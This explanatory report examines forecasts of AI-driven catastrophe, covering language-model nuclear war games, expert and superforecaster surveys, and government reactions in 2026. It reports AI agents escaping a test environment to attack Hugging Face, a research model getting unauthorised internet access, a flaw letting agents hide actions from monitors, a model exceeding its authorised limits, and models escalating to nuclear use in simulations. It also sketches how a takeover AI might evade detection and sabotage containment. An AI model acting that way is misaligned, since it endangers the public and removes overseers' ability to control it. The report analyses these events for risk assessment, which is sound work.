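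The decision to attack can be written as a comparison. Let *p* be the chance that the rival's project will let it take control of the world and *L* the harm if it does. Let *q* be the chance that an attack on the project leads to nuclear war and *W* the harm from that war. If an attack would certainly stop the project, it looks worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *q* × *W*.

A leader who thinks the two outcomes equally bad would attack whenever *p* is greater than *q*. AI researchers know more about *p* and strategists know more about *q*, though whether a superintelligence could take control is also partly outside AI researchers' field. If a government's AI advisers said a rival was a year from superintelligence, the government would have a stronger reason to attack even if the advisers were wrong, so AI researchers' forecasts could affect the risk of war.

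Governments could instead agree to limit AI, but most participants in RAND's third workshop thought this infeasible or undesirable, and many thought it was impossible or would take unacceptable measures, such as interning AI researchers. Some AI researchers at the second workshop were more hopeful, because so few factories make advanced chips. Nuclear specialists' experience of arms control was useful here, but the point about chips came from AI researchers, who use them.

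### Language models in simulated crises

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models that are now long out of date play imaginary countries in a turn-based simulation. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply. No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, although the models sometimes reduced the level of violence.

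Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* describes the 95% first as games with nuclear strikes and then as games with "nuclear signalling", which may not be the same thing. It also reports that the models reached strategic nuclear threats in 76% of games. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its games but never started an all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 used them in 79% of its games and went on to all-out war in 14%.

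These percentages are consistent with 21 games in total, with each model playing 14, so GPT-5.2's 14% would be two games. A model with the same tendency would get through 14 games without an all-out war about 12% of the time, so Claude could easily have avoided one by luck. The finding that tactical nuclear use was common is much more reliable than any ranking of the models.

GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a time limit. When the game had an explicit deadline, it escalated sharply, often to the highest levels. Testing it only in open-ended games would have made it look safer than it was. For nuclear warning, this kind of failure matters most, because a real crisis would have a deadline.

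It is much harder to learn about real leaders from these games. National leaders have faced dozens of crises since 1945 without using a nuclear weapon, so players who use them in most games are not behaving like leaders. Payne himself notes that the taboo against nuclear weapons did not hold the models back. A language model also has no family or city to lose, and a game doesn't punish it for destroying the world unless the designer adds a penalty.

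Payne also found support for classic theories, including Thomas Schelling's ideas about commitment and Herman Kahn's about escalation. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the models' training data almost certainly covered these theories. The models may have been reproducing what strategists wrote, much as chatbots asked about extinction may have repeated published estimates. Human players also bring prior knowledge to a game, but few have read as much strategic theory.

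A better test compares models with people in the same game, as Max Lamparth and colleagues did in 2024 with 214 national security experts and a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the human teams but could be more aggressive, and their choices differed in important ways. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the results, so an analyst who used those models to predict how a particular leader would behave could be badly misled. The experts' choices may not match what people would do in a real crisis either, because the experts knew that nobody would die.

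The simulations are more informative about the advice an AI might give. Computer Weekly reports that American military planners now use Claude every day, together with the Pentagon's Maven system. An officer who asked such a system for options in a crisis might get a more aggressive list than a human colleague would write. That would matter even if the models controlled no weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing from escalation to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, where a model's bad advice could do harm long before a crisis.

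### The forecasts for 2045

In a 2024 study for the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, Williams and colleagues carried out the largest survey of nuclear specialists' forecasts. They asked for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The specialists needed at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree.

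| Group | People | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear specialists | 110 | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| American public | 401 | 10% | 1% to 35% |

The threshold for a nuclear catastrophe is about 0.1% of the world's population, so these numbers are far from extinction estimates. They also don't measure the danger of AI, because the question covered nuclear catastrophe from any cause. The researchers asked which conflict would be the most likely cause and offered Russia and NATO, China and the United States, the Korean peninsula, India and Pakistan, Israel and Iran, and "other". Some of the more worried respondents mentioned new military technology, but nobody had to say how much AI contributed to the risk.

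AI did come up in a question on whether nuclear states would declare that humans will stay in control of launches, and in one of the proposed policies. Under that policy, the five officially recognised nuclear powers would jointly assess the risks of AI in nuclear command and suspend high-risk models. The median specialist thought it would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20%, and the median superforecaster by 7%. A 20% cut to the specialists' 5% risk estimate would be one percentage point, but the median specialist's own estimates implied a cut of half a point.

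This is the closest the survey comes to forecasting the danger from AI in nuclear command. It suggests that specialists take the danger seriously, but not that it dominates their thinking. It is only a rough guide, because the median specialist expected each of the six general policies to cut the risk by at least 9%, including a ban on nuclear tests, which has nothing to do with AI. Respondents may have assigned some reduction to any policy they thought sensible. The survey is also two years old, and few respondents came from Russia, China or Korea, or from government or the armed forces.

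Specialists on nuclear weapons are not obviously better than non-experts at forecasting nuclear war. In a 1997 survey, 11 nuclear experts gave a median 29% chance that nuclear weapons would be used in combat by 2047, and 23 non-experts gave 30%. In 2005, 79 security specialists put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 20%. No attack happened, but an event with a 20% chance should not happen four times out of five.

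Good forecasters can also differ enormously. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes eight forecasters with excellent records who in March 2022 estimated the chance of dying in London from a Russian nuclear weapon within the next month. Their estimates ranged from 0.000000005% to 0.02%, a factor of four million. AI researchers straying outside their field therefore does not fully explain the disagreement about AI extinction.

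### What each field can test

Strategists can judge whether a government would see a cyberattack on its data centres as an act of war, whether a frightened leader would fire first, and which threats an enemy would believe. They can support these judgments with records of past crises, interviews with officials and exercises with military officers. Most of their evidence comes from states that avoided nuclear war, so they have few direct observations of how deterrence fails. They have no evidence from a government that faced a superintelligent rival.

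Machine learning researchers can find faults that no strategist would notice from a system's reports. They can change a few pixels in a satellite image and see whether a launcher disappears, or add a deadline to a crisis scenario and see whether the advice becomes more violent. Geist and Lohn describe participants who worried that an enemy would hack a decision-support system, poison its training data or manipulate its inputs. Developers would have to train a warning system largely on simulated attacks, because nobody has recordings of a real nuclear war. A system that did well in every simulation could still fail in a real crisis, and the researchers would be better than the generals at explaining why.

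Whether officers would notice such a failure in time depends on both. Researchers could put experienced officers in a simulated crisis, give half of them advice from an AI that was wrong in a known way, and shorten the deadline each round. If the officers caught the mistake with an hour to think but missed it with ten minutes, that would be better evidence about AI and nuclear war than more games between chatbots.

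## Predicting how governments and societies would respond

Every route to extinction involves people who might stop it. An officer may distrust an alarm, an inspector may notice a strange chemical plant, and a government may order a company to switch its systems off. Anyone who gives an unconditional probability of extinction is therefore also predicting how people would respond, whether or not they thought about it. Unlike a virus or a chip factory, the people being predicted can read the forecast and change what they do.

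### What a low estimate takes for granted

Let R be a strong response, meaning that governments and companies notice the danger in time and do enough to lower the risk a great deal. Then

P(extinction) = P(R) × P(extinction given R) + P(no R) × P(extinction given no R).

Two hypothetical forecasters can reach the same total from opposite beliefs.

| | Fears AI, trusts governments | Fears AI less, expects nothing of governments |
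|---|---|---|
| Chance of a strong response | 90% | 0% |
| Risk with a strong response | 1% | 1% |
| Risk without one | 40% | 5% |
| Unconditional risk | 4.9% | 5% |

Both forecasters would give a reporter the same number, 5%. But if a politician dropped regulation because of that number, the first forecaster would put the risk at 40%. A low estimate is therefore not an argument against regulation unless the forecaster also says what risk she expects without it. A high estimate alone is not an argument for regulation either, since a forecaster might put the risk at 40% and think that no law would change it.

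Some published estimates state their assumptions about the response, such as Marcus Williams's 70% for a world without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. The main question in AI Impacts' surveys didn't specify what to assume, so some who answered 5% may have been confident about the technology and others about governments. The superforecasters who reviewed Joe Carlsmith's premises gave only a 5% chance that a trillion-dollar AI disaster would lead to disempowerment, probably in some cases because they expected people to react to the damage.

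### Forecasts that change the outcome

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic example of a self-fulfilling prediction in 1948. Depositors hear that a sound bank is about to fail, rush to withdraw their money, and so make it fail. A forecast can also defeat itself, as when an epidemiologist predicts a severe winter epidemic, people stay at home, and the epidemic turns out mild.

Suppose that the risk from AI would be 20% if nobody published a forecast, and that each percentage point in a widely believed forecast frightened governments into cutting the risk by one point. A forecaster who published 20% would be wrong, because the risk would fall to zero. One who published 0% would be wrong too, because the risk would stay at 20%. The only figure that would still be true after everyone had read it is the solution of

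*p* = 20% − *p*,

which is 10%. The economist Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that a pollster can in principle find such a figure for an election, provided that voters' reactions don't jump suddenly as the published figure changes. But the pollster has to know how voters react, and nobody knows how far a p(doom) moves a legislature.

In this example the most accurate figure is 10% and the most useful one is 20%. People who want regulation have a reason to publish a higher number than they believe, and people who don't want it have a reason to publish a lower one. Forecasters can avoid most of the problem by publishing two conditional figures, the risk with a strong response and the risk without one. Readers might then change which case came about, but they would have much less effect on the figures themselves.

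The warnings of September 2026 may have worked in this way. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that a week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll from the November midterms, in which Democrats won majorities in both houses. The poll found that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on more than half of voters' choices. But nobody can say how much of the reaction was to the extinction probability, because "AI and data centres" also covers jobs and electricity bills, and the warnings came only weeks after an actual accident.

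### Why an accident might or might not bring a strong response

Optimists about this link expect a warning before any catastrophe. They think a dangerous AI will probably fail in some smaller way first, and that once people see the damage, governments will take steps that had been politically impossible. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that many researchers think harmful incidents or near misses, known in the field as "warning shots", will be necessary before governments accept strict and costly rules.

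Mengesha, of the University of Amsterdam, is more worried about what happens after an AI accident. Safety policies at the leading companies concentrate on preventing accidents, and hardly anyone has planned who would do what if one happened. A company that slows down bears the cost while everybody shares the benefit, so each has a reason to leave it to the others. Mengesha reports that Anthropic's rules let it lower its required safeguards if a rival passes the same capability threshold without them. An accident can also be hard to classify. If a model copied itself out of a company's computers but then failed to improve itself, officials might argue for weeks about whether it was an emergency.

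He also cites laboratory games about climate change, in which players pay into a common fund and all lose heavily if the fund misses a threshold. Players can often cooperate when they know the threshold, but cooperation collapses when they don't, even among people who understand the stakes and want it to succeed. A simple example with ten invented companies, each of which would lose 50 units in a disaster, shows the arithmetic.

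Suppose ten companies would each lose 50 units in a disaster. If they know that contributing 100 units in total will prevent it, each can contribute 10. A company that withheld its 10 would cause the disaster and lose 50, so it contributes. But if the threshold could be anywhere between 50 and 150, with every value equally likely, withholding 10 raises the chance of disaster by only ten percentage points. The company saves 10 and loses an average of 5 from the added risk. All ten companies reason this way and stop contributing, although 15 units from each would have guaranteed their safety. AI companies face the same kind of uncertainty, because nobody knows how capable an AI has to be before it can escape control for good.

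Nuclear regulators and health agencies learned to work together over decades of incidents. Mengesha thinks AI may not allow such gradual learning, because the potential harm is growing while the time to respond is shrinking. Some failures may also stay hidden until it is too late to act on them.

Optimists and pessimists can agree that a hidden failure brings no response and that a visible one brings some. They disagree about how many serious failures would be visible and whether the response would be strong enough to matter. Until 2026 there was very little evidence about the strength of the response.

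### After the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions) escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's later *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack lasted about two and a half days. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July.

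OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" (L.A. Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026), and its first large response was voluntary. On 18 August it announced that it was pausing some of its most advanced training and moving resources to safety (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). It attributed the pause to the attack and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the most dangerous level on the company's own scale of hacking ability (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). The pause was partly a response to a test result, which is encouraging because a test can give warning before anyone is harmed.

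In September one of OpenAI's research models got limited access to the internet, and the company again paused the training of its most capable models. The pause was short, at 11 days according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, but OpenAI says it used the time to look for weaknesses and fix them. Outsiders could only partly check this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a newer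 model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Anthropic's behaviour fits the pessimists' view better. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. In November, after about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The news agency AP reports METR's caveats, including that the speed-up may apply only to tasks that are easy to grade. METR's study ran from mid-August to late October, so the estimate is weak evidence of whether Anthropic slowed down after Amodei's appeal. The Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched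 his own, and that the company had withheld the causes of the speed-up partly so that rivals could not copy them (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

Governments also reacted quickly, at least in proposing laws. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, the congressmen Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might not have covered the accident that prompted it. The bill applies to systems that companies offer to others and to incidents outside structured testing, but the attack began during a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

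On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord, which Mascellino (2026) describes as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord is one page long and creates no enforceable federal requirements, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. The administration has since tried to strengthen it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by the end of January.

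A few days before the accord, the United States and China had agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the first meeting was due by November. The two governments describe the channel's purpose differently. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on "SI incidents" and the Chinese State Council on "AI incidents". The difference may be only in wording, since Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, but officials will have to agree on what the channel covers before the first emergency. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should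 stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Regulators and prosecutors had more power to compel answers. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The European Union requested information, and there was a hearing in Australia. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed an industry-wide probe on 30 September. But Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the probe began before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so a forecaster should not count it as a response. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, asking a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Scripps News'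 *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*. An OpenAI spokesman said the suit singled the company out for a problem that every major laboratory has found.

| Response | Days after OpenAI's disclosure | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Kill switch bill introduced | 2 | Nobody yet; still in committee in late November |
| OpenAI announces its first pause | 28 | Nobody but OpenAI |
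| Alabama announces its subpoena | 34 | State courts |
| US–China agreement to talk | 66 | Nobody |
| White House accord | 70 | Nobody |
| California sues | 118 | A court, if the state wins |

Congress was much slower. By early December there were three serious bills that would have given the federal government power to block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. The commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to apply. Even if the draft had become law on the day they wrote about it, those measures would have started in June 2028, nearly two years after the attack.

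### How a larger emergency would differ

These events give each view some support. Imagine a forecaster who thought the two equally likely before July. She decides that OpenAI was twice as likely to pause its training if the optimists are right (80% against 40%). She also decides that the lack of a binding federal law by December was nearly twice as likely if the pessimists are right (90% against 50%). Together these multiply the odds on the optimists by

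(0.8 ÷ 0.4) × (0.5 ÷ 0.9) = 1.1,

which moves her from 50% to 53%. Other people would choose other numbers, but she would need very lopsided ones to learn much from half a year of mixed evidence.

A disaster with thousands of deaths would probably bring a much stronger reaction than a break-in at a software company. Legislatures that usually take months or years to pass a law have passed emergency laws within days of terrorist attacks and bank failures. So the weak legal response in 2026 is poor evidence that governments would respond weakly to something worse.

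Other differences favour the pessimists. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, and OpenAI owned the agents and could contain them. Nobody had to work out which country or company was responsible, and the agents did not sabotage the response. An AI trying to take over would have strong reason to avoid detection, hide its origin, resist containment and sabotage the response.

Well-known incidents are also an unrepresentative sample. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to the same Reuters report in The Straits Times, but the subpoena, the lawsuit and the kill switch bill are mainly about one incident. A forecaster who studied only that incident would overestimate how strongly people usually react to AI failures.

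Finally, the evidence from 2026 covers one unusual year, mostly in one country. The election and a spying scandal involving the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most advanced AI chips, probably helped put AI on the agenda. But WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* reports that Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back. The same accident under another president, or in a year without an election, might have had quite different consequences. Even economic interest doesn't reliably predict how a government will respond. According to the L.A. Times, investment in AI companies helped turn California's budget deficit into a surplus, yet California sued one of the biggest.

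### The forecasting record on politics and society

Political scientists, historians and emergency management specialists study how governments behave, so predicting how governments and societies would respond falls within their expertise more than that of machine learning researchers. But the evidence that these specialists can forecast such responses is weak.

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is the best-known test of expert political forecasting. Over about two decades, he collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people whose work was commenting or advising on politics and economics. He usually gave them three possible outcomes, in which something stayed the same, increased or decreased. On average, they were roughly as accurate as someone choosing at random, and simple rules that extended the recent trend did better. Events they called impossible or nearly impossible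 happened about 15% of the time, and more than a quarter of the events they called certain did not happen. Specialists were hardly better on their own subject than well-informed people from other fields.

Tetlock borrowed terms from an essay by Isaiah Berlin to divide the experts into hedgehogs, who fitted everything to one big idea, and foxes, who drew on many ideas and doubted themselves. The foxes forecast better than the hedgehogs. He later found superforecasters who were much better than chance, but mostly on questions that resolved within about a year. In his earlier study, accuracy had fallen towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead, and Evan Hubinger's 10% estimate covers ten years.

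Igor Grossmann and many colleagues published a more recent test in 2023, *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*. Teams of social scientists received past data on subjects such as political polarisation, life satisfaction and racial bias in the United States, and made monthly forecasts for the following year. In the first tournament, 86 teams submitted 359 forecasts. In the second, six months later, 120 teams submitted 546, and earlier entrants could revise theirs. On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical models, such as one that predicts the historical average, or than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public.

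That result is less damning than it sounds. The first tournament began in the spring of 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting what the teams were trying to predict, though a large AI accident would be disruptive too. Teams also did better if they had expertise in the subject, came from several disciplines, used simple models and relied on past data. Those findings support consulting specialists if they work with people from other fields. Relying on past data is the hardest of these practices to apply to AI, because there had been hardly any comparable accidents before July 2026.

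Neither study quite addressed the right question, because monthly averages of opinion move slowly, whereas a decision to shut down a data centre may depend on a few officials during one night. Crisis exercises come closer to testing such decisions. RAND has run a series of them about advanced AI, called *Infinite Potential*, in which participants play members of the US National Security Council. In the scenario it described in 2025, they faced a wave of cyberattacks without knowing whether a foreign state, some other group or an AI was behind it, and much of what they were prepared to do depended on the answer. Exercises like this can reveal that officials lack a legal power or phone number they need. But organisers run each scenario a few times at most, which is too few to estimate probabilities.

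Mengesha has proposed that a public authority publish a list of possible AI emergencies, and that companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies file plans for each, stating what would trigger action and what they promise to do. Some might also post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act. The plans would help governments, and they would also let forecasters start from written promises and, after each accident, compare them with what people did. Forecasters can already do a small version of this with the accord's deadlines. Anyone who claims to know how institutions will respond to AI could write down now the probability that all six companies will have hired an auditor by 31 December, and the probability that Congress will have passed a binding law by the end of 2027.

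## What specialists in nuclear, biological and climate risk estimate

Specialists in nuclear war, disease and climate change have also estimated the probability of human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute collected their estimates between June and October 2022 in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where they debated 59 questions with AI experts and superforecasters. According to the tournament's report, the 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reverses the two numbers, but she also lists forecasts from 88 superforecasters, so the report must be right.

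### How the tournament worked

The experts were 32 specialists in AI, 12 in nuclear weapons, 12 in biological risks and nine in climate change, plus 15 generalists who study long-run risks to humanity. Everyone first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the members argued again before giving new forecasts.

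Because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, the institute used a method called reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants also predicted what other experts and superforecasters would say, and scored better the closer they came. A forecaster who put a risk at 5% could say so and still earn a high score by correctly predicting that most superforecasters would say 0.4%. The institute also gave prizes for well-argued reasons.

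### Each field's view of its own danger

The table gives median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 from each cause.

| Cause | Specialists in that danger | Superforecasters | General public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Any cause | About 6% (all experts) | 1% | 5% |

AI specialists rated the danger from AI about eight times higher than superforecasters did, and nuclear specialists rated the danger from nuclear war about seven times higher. A later reanalysis of the raw data puts the nuclear specialists' estimate at 3% instead of 0.55%, which would make the gap much wider. Nuclear specialists were also more worried than superforecasters in the 2024 survey about a nuclear catastrophe by 2045. AI specialists are therefore not unusual in worrying more about their own subject than superforecasters do. Specialists may know about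 dangers that superforecasters miss, or people who are already worried may be more likely to choose these careers.

Not every specialist necessarily thinks their own field is the likeliest to end humanity. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that participants gave AI the highest extinction risk. Nuclear specialists put the extinction risk from nuclear war at 0.55%, less than a fifth of the risk AI specialists gave AI. A stricter test would compare each nuclear specialist's own estimates for nuclear war and AI. The raw answers are public, so anyone can do this, but a dozen specialists are too few to settle much.

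The institute's funders worried that debating engineered pathogens might spread dangerous ideas, so the institute left extinction by disease out of the main tournament and asked about it once, in a survey afterwards. The median superforecaster put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.01% from engineered pathogens and 0.0018% from natural ones. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls the tournament's forecasts the gold standard for the risk of biological catastrophe, but notes that superforecasters and domain experts disagreed substantially.

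The climate specialists were asked to forecast warming, not extinction from climate change, and their answers were similar to the superforecasters'. Scott Alexander noted in Astral Codex Ten that the two groups gave similar estimates wherever there was good past data. On the chance of a very deadly natural plague by 2100, experts said 8% and superforecasters 4%, though he thinks history alone would suggest about 20%. The groups differed much more on events that have never happened.

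### Where the two groups part on AI

Forecasters in the tournament also estimated the probability of a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Dividing the superforecasters' median for extinction by their median for catastrophe shows roughly how likely they thought a catastrophe was to kill nearly everyone.

| Danger, by 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
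|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear war was nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that an AI catastrophe was about ten times as likely as a nuclear one to end in extinction. Alexander guesses this is because an AI can deliberately hunt down survivors.

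AI specialists gave 12% for an AI catastrophe and 3% for extinction, a ratio of 25%. Dividing medians from different questions gives only a rough ratio, but 25% is close to the other group's 18%. The two groups disagreed mainly about whether AI would kill hundreds of millions of people. The superforecasters who estimated the probabilities of Joe Carlsmith's premises differed from him mainly on what would follow a trillion-dollar disaster. Together, the two exercises suggest that the main dispute is over whether an expensive accident would lead to mass death.

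A survey after the tournament supports the same conclusion. It asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour or change the economy as much, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI specialists' rose from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from those above because fewer people took this survey.) Assuming that the technology would arrive narrowed the gap between the groups only from about ninefold to sixfold.

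In the teams' written arguments, which Hadshar collects, several sceptics thought that killing the last few thousand people would be too much trouble for an AI. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand in uncontacted tribes. Another compared remote villagers to raccoons, which people don't bother to exterminate because they pose no threat. The worried side answered that an AI could kill such people without targeting them, for example by removing oxygen from the air to stop metal from corroding.

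Superforecasters gave low estimates of AI risk but still considered it important. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put nuclear risk first only in a question asked after the tournament, about how to divide $50 billion in a hypothetical world where nobody yet spent anything on preventing catastrophes.

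### How far to trust the experts' medians

Individual estimates varied widely around the median. Among superforecasters, the highest estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. The AI specialists gave estimates spread fairly evenly from about one in a thousand to near certainty, apart from two much lower answers. They disagreed even more about earlier dates.

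The groups were also small, with only 29 AI specialists answering the extinction question. If they were a random sample of their profession, the usual 95% confidence interval for the profession's median would run from the ninth-lowest answer to the ninth-highest. That range is nearly as wide as the middle half of the answers (0.25% to 12%). For 12 nuclear specialists, the interval would run from the third-lowest answer to the third-highest.

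The experts weren't a random sample. The institute recruited them partly through organisations that work on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. According to its report, 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that gives extinction risks a high priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The report also found that 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working on such risks. Experts were much more likely than superforecasters to drop out (51% against 19%), and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject.

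It is also unclear how much machine learning the AI specialists knew. Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster and was more worried about AI than most, wrote that he "didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning". He thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he met. Another participant, who was less worried, complained that most of the worried people he met had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning. The institute says its sample included well-published researchers from leading laboratories, and McCluskey dealt with only a small fraction of the 169 participants, so all three accounts may be true. Still, the 3% is better described as the opinion of people who study the risks of AI than of people who train models, for whom AI Impacts' surveys are a better guide.

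### Percentages and odds

The institute also tested how much the wording of a question affects the answers that members of the public give. When it asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was 1 in 30 million, lower by a factor of 1.5 million.

Neither 5% nor 1 in 30 million is probably a considered opinion. People who answer in percentages tend to choose from the range they normally use, and 5% feels small. But 1 in 30 million for all causes together is much lower than Toby Ord's estimate of one in a million for asteroids and comets alone. The examples may have lowered people's answers just as the percentage format raised them, and the experiment can't separate the two effects because it changed both at once.

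An employee of the institute thought the wording probably affected the tournament's participants less, since most experts already had views and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect would matter. If asking for odds lowered the AI specialists' answers by a factor of only 100, their 3% would become 0.03%, which is below the superforecasters' figure. AI Impacts also asks for percentages, so it would be worth asking half of its next sample for odds instead.

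### Why so few people changed their minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that neither side changed its estimates because people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when nobody can prove them wrong for decades. As evidence, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were about the long run. The first finding is unsurprising if people were counted as strong believers because of their high long-run estimates. The overestimate is better evidence, because the believers had spent months reading what the others thought.

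Participants had more ordinary explanations. Some were tired by the time the two sides met, and one thought comment threads were a poor way to discuss anything so complicated. McCluskey would have preferred to focus on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would surpass human abilities, instead of spreading the discussion over dozens of questions. He found that many superforecasters saw recent AI progress as the usual hype. His main success was with someone who doubted that an AI could ever understand cause and effect. That person became less doubtful after McCluskey recommended the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who studies causation.

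Forecasters with better reciprocal scores, which measure how well someone predicts other people's forecasts, tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. The top-scoring fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, and the top-scoring fifth of AI specialists, only five people, had 0.24%. Superforecasters scored better mainly because they were good at predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar points out that they are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. A high score may therefore reflect knowledge of the group rather than knowledge of AI.

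### Checking the forecasts in 2025

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's short-range questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute compared them with the forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities each group had assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

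| AI result | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

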